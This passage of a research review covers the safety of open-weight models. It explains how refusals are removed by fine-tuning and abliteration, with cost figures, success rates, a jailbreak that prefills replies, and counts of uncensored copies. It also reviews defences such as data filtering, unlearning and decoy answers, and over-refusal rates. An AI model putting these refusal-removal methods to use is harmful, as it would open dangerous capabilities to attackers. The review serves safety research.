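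Researchers can study this effect in small models under controlled conditions. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5 models on about 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content. A keyword search flagged 146 of them, nearly all because they mentioned the poison ricin in a science problem. The experiments also include small models from Google and Mistral, and the proposed mechanism is not specific to China.

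DeepSeek's Speciale version fits this pattern, since it reasons better than V3.2 but is much less resistant to jailbreaks. Tong and colleagues suggest that specialised reasoning used capacity that the model needed for safety. They didn't test that idea, and DeepSeek may instead have given Speciale less refusal training.

Reasoning before answering can also make a model harder to attack. When Conley and Chang switched on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 88% to 43%. Training on reasoning problems alone can weaken a model's refusals, but a model that has learned to apply safety rules is more likely to detect a disguised request if it works through the request first.

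The damage also seems repairable. *ThinkSafe* (2026) presents a method that steers a reasoning model towards refusing, has it write its own examples of safe reasoning, and then trains it on them. This could work only if the model can still recognise harmful requests after its reasoning training.

But repairs can make a model less useful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two kinds of safety training on a small Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Both made it refuse every harmful request that appeared whole in a long text, but not every one that it had to piece together from fragments. They also raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 1.6% to 41% with one kind of training and 36% with the other. A company might well decide to release the model without this training.

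Users' dislike of refusals is a plausible cause of weaker safeguards. F5 Labs notes that security teams find Chinese open-weight models attractive because stronger safeguards can get in the way of legitimate work. Timm and colleagues used open-weight models to rate their test requests because closed ones often refused. There is good evidence that needless refusals are a nuisance, but much less that any developer weakened its safeguards to avoid them. Chang and colleagues infer from Qwen's behaviour and documents that Alibaba's training tends to put helpfulness first. A developer also doesn't have to weaken safeguards to reduce needless refusals, since other researchers found almost no correlation between how often open models refuse harmless requests and how often they answer harmful ones.

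Lack of money is a less convincing explanation. Google, Meta and xAI have far more money than Moonshot, yet some of their models did much worse than Kimi K2.5 against the same kinds of public jailbreaks. Developers may still give safeguards lower priority because the people who test and train for refusals could be improving the model's abilities instead. That is a reasonable guess, but developers would have to publish their safety budgets for anyone to check it.

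There is even less evidence that training a model on other models' outputs weakens its refusals. Cisco suggested this about DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 but did not test it. The effect should depend on which outputs the developer uses. The training data will contain few refusals if it consists only of another model's solutions to mathematics problems, but *ThinkSafe* points out that developers also use larger models' safe answers to teach smaller ones to refuse. A researcher could test whether such training weakens refusals by training two copies of the same model on another model's outputs and leaving the refusals out for one copy.

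Another conjecture is that Chinese developers concentrate on controlling political content and neglect safeguards against weapons development and cyberattacks. CAISI has found signs of political control in Chinese models, but this doesn't show that other safeguards suffered as a result. Cisco, F5 Labs and Tong and colleagues didn't compare political controls with other safeguards. The conjecture also can't explain the weak results of Mistral, Llama or Grok. If it were true, the Chinese models with the strictest political controls would probably refuse dangerous requests less often than other Chinese models of similar ability. Testers could check this with the published weights.

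## How changing the weights removes refusals, and at what cost

People who hold a model's weights can remove most of its refusals with a few hundred prompts and one graphics processor, or with a few hundred dollars' worth of further training. The altered model usually keeps most of its ability. Companies can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data. Giving a model a dangerous skill it lacks is much harder, as OpenAI found when it tried to make its own open-weight model as dangerous as possible. Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to alter one themselves, because others have published thousands of altered copies.

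### Why refusals are fragile

Safety training mostly changes whether a model begins to refuse, and it leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. If p is the probability that a model refuses a certain request, then

log-odds of refusal = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A model whose log-odds of refusing are 4 refuses 98% of the time. If someone changes the weights so that the log-odds fall by 6, to −2, the refusal rate drops to 12%. The change does not alter the answer the model could give. If the model is right 60% of the time when it answers, the chance of getting a correct answer rises from about 1% to 53%. If it had never learned the subject, the chance would have stayed at zero.

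By the same arithmetic, a high refusal rate is a poor guide to tamper resistance. A model with log-odds of 8 refuses 99.97% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from 98% in a test with 30 or 50 requests. But after the same fall of 6, it would still refuse 88% of the time. This is a simplification, because real changes to the weights don't affect every request equally.

Direct evidence indicates that the underlying abilities survive safety training. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews a study in which a common form of safety training taught a model to bypass its ability to produce toxic text but left that ability intact. Another study estimated that about 3% of a model's parameters are critical to safety and that these are largely separate from the ones that make it useful.

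Research from 2024 suggests why such a small change can have such a large effect. It found that safety training mainly alters the first few words of a reply, so further training that changes those words can also change the rest. This fits FAR.AI's later success in getting past Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals by writing the start of its answers.

In the same year, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 chat models depended largely on one "direction" in their internal activity. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, and a direction is a pattern of increases and decreases across those numbers. Adding the pattern made the models refuse requests they normally answered, and removing it made them answer requests they normally refused. Because the researchers changed the activity instead of only observing it, these results are good evidence that the pattern helps cause refusals.

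*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) cites later research showing that refusal in newer models involves several directions, some of them specific to one category of harm. Young considers the evidence mixed. In one study, researchers found several distinct directions, but steering the model with any of them had almost the same effect. In another, a single direction dominated in Llama-3-8B, while weaker ones, such as one linked to role-play, adjusted it. The dispute matters less to attackers than to theorists, because removing one component may be enough to stop refusals even if there are several.

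Models also seem to represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. A model altered so that it no longer refuses may therefore still detect that a request is harmful. This could explain why some altered models give a warning and then answer anyway.

### Deliberate fine-tuning

The early demonstrations used models that few people would choose today. In 2023, Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training with only ten examples, for less than $0.20, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes several others from the same period. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200, Gade and colleagues did the same to the 13-billion-parameter version in a project called BadLlama, and Yang and colleagues used about a hundred examples.

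The best recent cost estimate comes from an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5 in April 2026 by researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University and other institutions. According to *Kimi K2.5*, a machine-written digest, one tester used less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work to reduce the model's refusals from 100% to 5% while preserving its core abilities. *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* gives the same cost and time. Both accounts are second-hand, so the figures warrant some caution, but they are consistent with the earlier results.

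Attackers also need less data than they used to. Russinovich cites a reinforcement learning method that needs only one prompt and no example answer, so attackers who use it don't have to collect or write any harmful material.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that Qi and colleagues' attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service, and concludes that restricting open weights would not fix the more basic weakness. This is a fair objection to relying on closed weights alone, but a provider that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, test the resulting model, filter its answers and close the account. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that the weakness is far cheaper to exploit, and irreversible, when the weights are public. The prices above don't support the claim about cost, since the 20-cent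 attack used a hosted service, but the claim about irreversibility is much stronger.

### Accidental loss

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. *DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four models on a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, then sent them harmful requests from two public test sets.

| Model | Harmful compliance after fine-tuning, first test set | Second test set |
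|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium | 62% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24% | 31% |

These rates include any harmful requests the models would have answered before fine-tuning, so they don't directly measure the loss of refusals. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the models without the training examples that their method rated as riskiest, which gives a better idea of that loss. Compliance fell to between 11% and 15% for Qwen3-4B and between 9% and 12% for Gemma 3 12B. Leaving out examples at random reduced it by only two or three percentage points. Most of the harmful compliance in these two models therefore came from training on examples that nobody had written to cause harm.

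As with reasoning training, the likely reason is that the new examples contain few refusals, if any. Some examples may do more damage than others because they resemble harmful requests. Wu and colleagues describe a cybersecurity question that Llama treats as routine technical help, but fine-tuning Qwen on it could make Qwen comply with more harmful requests.

A company can remove a model's refusals by accident, with no work or expense beyond the fine-tuning it had already planned, and may never notice. A bank that fine-tunes Qwen on its customer correspondence will check whether the model answers customers well, but may not check whether it still refuses to write malware. The developer's safety results no longer apply to the bank's version. The loss matters most when the public can use the fine-tuned version, because people can then misuse the model without having to change it themselves.

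### Abliteration

Abliteration targets the internal activity behind refusals. It requires a few hundred prompts and one graphics processor, but no examples of harmful answers. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, writes that it takes minutes on consumer hardware.

Young compared an older and a newer model in each of five pairs, editing their weights with three or four established methods and one recent alternative. He then tested the edited models on 972 harmful prompts that he had not used in the editing, and another AI model graded the responses.

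| Model | Release | Refused before | Refused after the most effective edit | Refused after the least effective edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 76.8% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 89.9% | 14.0% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 88.3% | 26.6% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 89.3% | 0.6% | 90.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | March 2025 | 83.2% | 3.6% | 33.5% |
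| Olmo 3.1 32B | December 2025 | 84.1% | 10.8% | 68.3% |
| Mistral Small 2409 | September 2024 | 55.7% | 3.7% | 32.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | June 2025 | 73.6% | 4.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 72.1% | 4.7% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 88.5% | 18.0% | 73.8% |

Young found that older editing methods do not consistently work worse on newer models, although the developer of the recent alternative had claimed that they increasingly fail. Across the model pairs, the average refusal rate after applying the older methods ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher on the newer model. It rose most clearly in the Olmo pair, but the recent alternative worked about equally well on both Olmo models. If an attacker tries every method and keeps the best result, the average refusal rate is 8.5% for the five older models and 9.5% for the five newer ones.

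The exact percentages are not very stable. When Young repeated the search for the best edit on the two small Qwen models with different random choices, the refusal rate typically changed by about 9 percentage points, and in one case by 25. On the larger models, he searched only once for each method. He also limited the number of attempts and how far an edit could change the model's ordinary behaviour, whereas an attacker can keep trying. Other people have published altered copies that refuse even less often. One copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, and one of Olmo 3.1 32B refused 0.7%.

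The loss of ability was usually small. Young measured knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming on five benchmarks, and the altered models' average scores changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points. The published copies stayed within 1 point of the originals. But correcting one method to account for a feature of Gemma's design removed more refusals from Gemma 4 31B and lowered its average score by 21 points. An unskilled attacker could therefore end up with a badly damaged model, though an attacker who tests the result can discard it and try again.

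Benchmarks may also miss changes in a model's judgement. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares how original and altered Gemma and Qwen models responded to the same evidence about financial markets. The altered models bet on a favourable outcome 7 to 12 percentage points more often but were no better at predicting the market. The edit made Gemma less confident and Qwen more confident. Someone who removes refusals because they are annoying may therefore get worse advice on subjects unrelated to safety.

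In Young's four larger pairs, another automated grader judged 75% of the altered models' non-refusals harmful and the rest vague, evasive or otherwise harmless. People who make altered copies often count refusals by searching for stock phrases, and for individual models this count differed from the AI grader's by an average of 7 percentage points. In an informal comparison Young cites, the phrase search found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts and an AI grader found more than 33, so a copy advertised as almost free of refusals may still refuse many prompts.

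### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how much harm a capable attacker could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, first to stop it refusing and then to make it as good as possible at biology and cyberattacks. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialised data and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They left out AI self-improvement, another risk OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from dangerous in that area.

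The researchers easily removed the model's refusals by using reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with slight adjustments to the training it kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They don't give a separate cost for this step, since the million-dollar budget covers the whole imagined attack.

For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it public and private sets of specialist questions, along with laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 competition-style security puzzles that require breaking into a system to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level puzzles for testing.

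The researchers compared the result with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking and OpenAI's own closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what someone might get by jailbreaking a closed model.

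The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It generally outperformed the other open-weight models, though often by a small margin. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and around 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It was far worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

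The cyber training barely helped. The model's score on professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attacks without hints. The model failed mostly because it mismanaged its time, misused its tools or gave up too early, and training on more puzzles didn't correct those habits. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker might make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would risk being noticed on a live system.

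OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open-weight models but didn't substantially advance them. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High level in either area. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

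OpenAI wanted to publish the model, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The comparison with other open-weight models was nevertheless unfavourable to gpt-oss, because the researchers didn't fine-tune the others or give them the same tools. A more serious doubt is whether an attacker could do better than the researchers did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their tools were simple, and that teaching the model more biology from documents might have improved it.

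They also raise a problem with judging each release by how much it adds to what is already available. A series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any developer having taken a large step. Open-weight models have improved a good deal since then. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, so the finding that gpt-oss was safe to release can't be applied to current models, though the same method can be used to test them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of any open-weight model requires testing it under malicious fine-tuning.

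### Removing a refusal and adding a skill

The gpt-oss study is unusually good evidence for distinguishing a model's refusal to help from its inability to help. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of 20%, so much of the knowledge must have been there already. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using the browser. On the cyber tests, the released model never refused, so anti-refusal training had no hidden ability to uncover.

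Studies of abliteration have found similar results. In one that Young cites, the edit raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47% but raised the score on a security task only from 46% to 50%. In another, altered programming models agreed to insert security flaws into code, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

Unlike removing a refusal, adding a skill requires good examples of the skill and a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. People without that expertise would struggle to train the model or notice when its answers are wrong, and people who have it gain less from the model. This obstacle is smaller in programming, where a computer can often check whether code works, although such checks didn't help much in OpenAI's experiment.

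The cost of removing refusals is therefore a good measure of the risk only when the model already has the dangerous ability. Removing refusals from a small model may make it offensive and occasionally useful to a criminal, but won't give it much new information about weapons. The strongest models already have dangerous abilities, and refusals are one of the few things that keep users from reaching them, so the same few hundred dollars gives a user access to much more.

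### Whether size raises the cost

Published results suggest that the cost of removing refusals rises more slowly than model size. Kimi K2.5 belongs to a series with about a trillion parameters, roughly 14 times as many as the Llama model that Lermen and colleagues altered in 2023. The reported upper limit on the cost was two and a half times as high, at $500 compared with $200. These figures can't be used to predict the cost for a larger model, because they are only upper limits and computing prices and methods changed in between. The difference in cost may be small partly because Kimi models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, which reduces the computing needed for training.

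*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, 2026) also tested abliteration at this scale, on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, and sorted models into three tiers by how susceptible they were. Young compared 24 open models and reports that susceptibility didn't depend on size. The developer's safety training and the model's design were better predictors.

Memory is a more definite obstacle. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes, about a hundred times as much as Qwen3.8-27B. Just holding them would take 35 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. An attacker who wants to test many edits must also run the model after each one. The few hundred dollars spent on Kimi K2.5 may not cover this for K3, which is almost three times as large.

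But anyone who wants to use Kimi K3 privately has to solve the memory problem anyway. A group that can run the model can probably afford to alter it, so size restricts who can use a very large model more than it protects the model's refusals. The group can also publish the altered weights or sell access to them, and its customers would need no special hardware.

### Ready-made copies

Altered copies of popular models are easy to find. Russinovich writes that they appear within days of practically every popular open-weight model's release. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have fine-tuned many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards.

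*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or under 2%. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that a later search of the site found 12,360 pages connected with removing safeguards.

| Kind of page, September 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
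| Original uncensored model | 3,471 |
| Compressed copy of an uncensored model | 8,164 |
| Mixture of several models | 547 |
| Data for training a model to be harmful | 178 |

The two searches used different methods and definitions, so their similar totals don't mean that growth has stopped. The later search relied on lists of keywords and known producers, and on an AI model to sort the results, so it would have missed altered copies with unremarkable names.

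The compressed copies run on cheaper computers than the originals, and there are more than two for every original. They are often made by someone other than the person who removed the refusals, so if Hugging Face deleted an original, the compressed versions on other pages would still be available. The site also does little to restrict uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that only 16.5% of them carried a label marking them as not suitable for all audiences, and the label doesn't prevent downloads.

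The uncensored models in the 2025 count averaged 15,461 downloads each, which would make about 179 million in total. A few very popular models account for a good part of this. The tenth most downloaded had about 2.6 million, so the top ten together had at least 26 million. Download counts don't measure how many people used the models.

Many people want an uncensored model for harmless reasons. Abliteration also reduces needless refusals, and 41 of the 42 altered models in Young's tests refused significantly fewer harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues mention R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the search company Perplexity retrained to answer questions that were politically censored in the original. The label "uncensored" covers both such models and ones that will help with almost anything.

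People may also use an altered model without looking for one. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counts 1,643 software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that incorporate an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default. Someone can install such a program without knowing what abliteration is, or even that the model once refused requests.

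## Safeguards meant to survive download

A developer can't stop people from altering published weights, so a lasting safeguard has to survive the changes or leave the attacker with little of value. Methods that train a finished model to keep its refusals or forget dangerous material have usually failed after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data has worked for much longer in tests, although the model can still use that information when someone puts it in the prompt. In late 2026, Moonshot and Tencent filtered hacking material from the training of two large open-weight models. Judging by Moonshot's own figures, the filtering had a fairly small effect, probably because much of the skill needed for hacking comes from programming.

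### Training against simulated attacks

Ordinary refusal training prepares a model for difficult prompts but not for changes to its weights. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues tried to address this with a method called TAR. It simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. It also trains the model to stay useful for ordinary work. After many rounds, harmful fine-tuning should progress only slowly.

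The protection depends on how well the simulated attacks match real ones. Simulations take computing time, so a developer can run only a few kinds of short attack, whereas an attacker can train for longer, on different data or with a different method. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarises re-tests by Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025), which found that TAR struggled to withstand fine-tuning. The protected models also wrote less fluently and lost ability in unrelated subjects.

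Other methods of the period did little better. O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning could consistently undo the existing techniques within a few hundred steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after the model processes a small batch of examples. At the speed of the researchers' own experiments, 300 steps would take about half an hour on two graphics processors.

Several newer methods try to protect refusals against abliteration. Russinovich describes ART, which trains the model against a simulated edit of its weights. In its developers' own tests, variants of the edit still succeeded 49% to 68% of the time. Another method adds a false signal to the model's internal activity on harmful prompts, so that abliteration software removes the false signal and leaves the real refusals intact. When the attacker adjusts the measurement to account for the false signal, the attack success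 rate returns to 65%.

These rates are well short of 100%, so the methods may slow an attacker down, but he needs only one attack that works. Russinovich also cites a broad comparison in which existing defences weakened when testers varied the attack. So a developer who tests only the standard version of an attack will probably overestimate the protection.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. If it worked, even a jailbroken model would have no answer to give. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods, trains the model further on harmless and hazardous text. This training preserves the model's internal activity on harmless text but pushes its activity on hazardous text into an unrelated pattern, which scrambles the model's processing of the subject.

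O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking made a model much less able to answer questions about dangerous biology, but fine-tuning it on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly removed the protection. Text unrelated to biology can't have taught the model those answers, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Fine-tuning also defeated a stronger version of circuit breaking, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training to provoke the unwanted behaviour and then trains the model against it.

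A 2023 study by Jain and colleagues similarly concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. The main advantage of unlearning is that a developer can apply it to an existing model, whereas data filtering requires training a new one.

### Filtering dangerous biology from the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, ran the most thorough public test of filtering. They built their filter from 24,453 documents on biology with both legitimate and dangerous uses. A language model listed the key terms in these documents, and a simple search flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. About 92% passed. A small AI classifier could then check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. This classifier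 used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. For a milder version, they used the classifier in the final stage and removed only 5% of the documents there.

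The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

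The filtering caused no measurable loss in unrelated subjects, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension. The researchers acknowledge that it may have had effects these tests miss, because they removed a lot of text and deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. Some of that text was presumably useful to biology students and doctors.

They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents, for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, over ten times as much as earlier methods had achieved. Filtering and circuit breaking also turned out to have different weaknesses:

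| What the attacker does | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes it on unrelated text | Protection holds | Protection quickly fails |
| Fine-tunes it on dangerous biology | Protection holds for up to 10,000 steps | Protection fails much sooner |
| Puts the missing information in the prompt | Protection fails | Protection holds |
| Fine-tunes it and puts the information in the prompt | Protection fails | Protection fails |

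To test the models with information in the prompt, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract, so an attacker could give a model a search tool to find what it had never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone with a search tool could read the text without the model's help. This reply works for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a long project, in which a model might combine many papers and explain them to a beginner. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented it from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied information.

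Ten thousand steps is also not very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can manage that can probably keep going. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be a greater obstacle, because WMDP's data and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. But if one group published such data, others could use it for free. The filter may also have matched the attack unusually well, since the researchers took its key terms from the same documents they later used for fine-tuning. A developer can't know so precisely what an attacker will try to teach the model.

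The models in the study were small, had no chatbot training and were weaker than other open models of their size. The test measured knowledge of facts, not the ability to plan or carry out an attack. The result is still the best evidence that any model-level safeguard can survive serious fine-tuning, but researchers would have to repeat the study with a much larger model to show that the result holds at the scale of Kimi or GLM.

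The researchers also tried training the models on false biology, on the theory that false knowledge would be harder to correct than missing knowledge. This didn't work, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that resembled biology helped them guess.

Filtering also seems to protect much less against bad behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A model doesn't need precise facts to be rude or to attempt a harmful request, so it can learn those tendencies from almost anywhere in its training data.

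### Decoy answers

In August 2026, Russinovich proposed Fool's Gold, a method that assumes an attacker will succeed in removing a model's refusals. As published, the model refuses harmful requests as usual. After abliteration, it answers them fluently, but many answers contain a critical error, such as a wrong quantity or steps in the wrong order. An attacker who can't identify the flawed answers can't rely on any of them.

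To produce this behaviour, the developer simulates abliteration during training and teaches the model to give false answers in that state. Separate training preserves the published model's refusals and harmless answers. Russinovich checked the mechanism by teaching a Qwen model to write a harmless marker instead of false answers. On new prompts, the marker appeared in 0.55% of answers before abliteration and 99.98% afterwards. When he taught the marker without the simulation, it appeared in 78% of answers before abliteration and 0.14% afterwards.

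He then tested the full method on eight models from five families, using requests about chemical and biological hazards. Seven met the criteria he had set in advance, including a Qwen model released after he had fixed the method and the test questions. In those seven, a grader found fatal errors in 51% to 90% of the answers after abliteration, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same attack. In the case with the smallest difference, at least 24% of the undefended model's answers had fatal errors.

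An attacker could try to find the truth by asking the same question many times. If the errors varied at random, the correct value would tend to win a vote among the answers, so the developer trains the model to falsify the same element in the same way each time. On Qwen3-14B, voting across 64 answers produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the prompts, while an attacker who could reliably check every answer would have got one for 41.7%. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being right, at least one of the 64 would be right 99.9% of the time, so the errors must have repeated often. The protection was much weaker on Qwen3.5-27B, where voting recovered correct procedures for many prompts.

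Russinovich lists several situations where the method does not protect a model. It has no effect on jailbreaks, because the decoys appear only after someone changes the weights. For instance, an attacker who has the short text that gets past Kimi K3.1 Pro's refusals would have no reason to remove those refusals. The method also fails if the original model is already public, since an attacker can use that instead, so it can't protect the millions of copies of Qwen and DeepSeek already in circulation. His claims also exclude attackers who can get correct information elsewhere and use it to repair the answers or retrain the model.

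Some false answers could be dangerous. A wrong quantity in a chemical procedure might cause an explosion instead of just making the procedure fail. Russinovich accepts that a developer would need stricter control over the content of the decoys before using them in a real release. The study shows that a model can learn to behave differently after an attack, a surprising and useful result, but the method isn't ready to protect a popular model.

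### Filtering hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026, a week after China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on AI hacking tools. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The licence allows people to modify and fine-tune them. Metro Libre describes the licence and the model's benchmark scores but mentions no safety report.

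During development, Moonshot found that its training data contained hacking material and tasks that involved searching for software flaws, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company removed them from mid-training, which follows a model's first broad training, and from reinforcement learning, but kept the general programming material.

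To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a similar version trained without these cuts. Its in-house test requires a model to find and exploit flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |
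| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filtering | 90.5% | 9.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of failed tasks, but the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Its score rose by 47.7 points, about 83% of the 57.2-point gain it would have made without filtering.

How much this hinders an attacker depends on the attack. If an attack required five such tasks in a row and success on each were independent, the unfiltered model would complete all five 61% of the time and the released one 35%. But if the attacker could try each task twice, the released model's chance would rise to 83%. Real failures are less random, since a model that lacks a technique may fail the same task every time. The test may also understate the effect of filtering, because many of its tasks were easy enough for both versions to solve.

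Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. It met that aim on this test, because the released model scored below DeepSeek's open-weight model and, Moonshot says, below the best closed ones. An attacker who can already download a stronger model gains little from K3.1 Pro. But the aim is modest, because small steps by many developers can still add up, as OpenAI's researchers warned when they tested gpt-oss.

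The filtering may have had little effect partly because K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, and K3 could already attack weakly defended networks in simulations. If Moonshot filtered only the later training data, the weights probably still contain most of what K3 had learned about hacking. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the start of training, so their evidence of tamper resistance does not apply to K3.1 Pro.

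No outsider appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Repeating that test on K3.1 Pro would show whether it is still well behind them. Moonshot's 81% can't be used for this comparison because it comes from a different set of tasks. The model's refusals are unlikely to make up for its remaining hacking ability, because FAR.AI got past almost all of them.

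No one seems to have published an attempt to restore the missing skill by fine-tuning, either. Restoring it might be fairly easy, because the model already programs well and security exercises are plentiful. But similar exercises barely improved gpt-oss, and Kimi's size would make the training expensive. A good experiment would be to fine-tune the released model on the kind of material Moonshot removed and measure how close its score on Moonshot's test comes to 90.5%. Even full success would add fewer than ten points, so an attacker may not find the training worth the trouble.

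Xiaojian Li, founder of the security company Fangcun AI, is more favourable, telling reporters that removing offensive material from training strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). The filtering does seem to have done little harm to performance. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a programming benchmark, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot also published a comparison with and without filtering, which makes its claim much easier to assess than a general statement that it had removed dangerous data.

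### Tencent's Hy4

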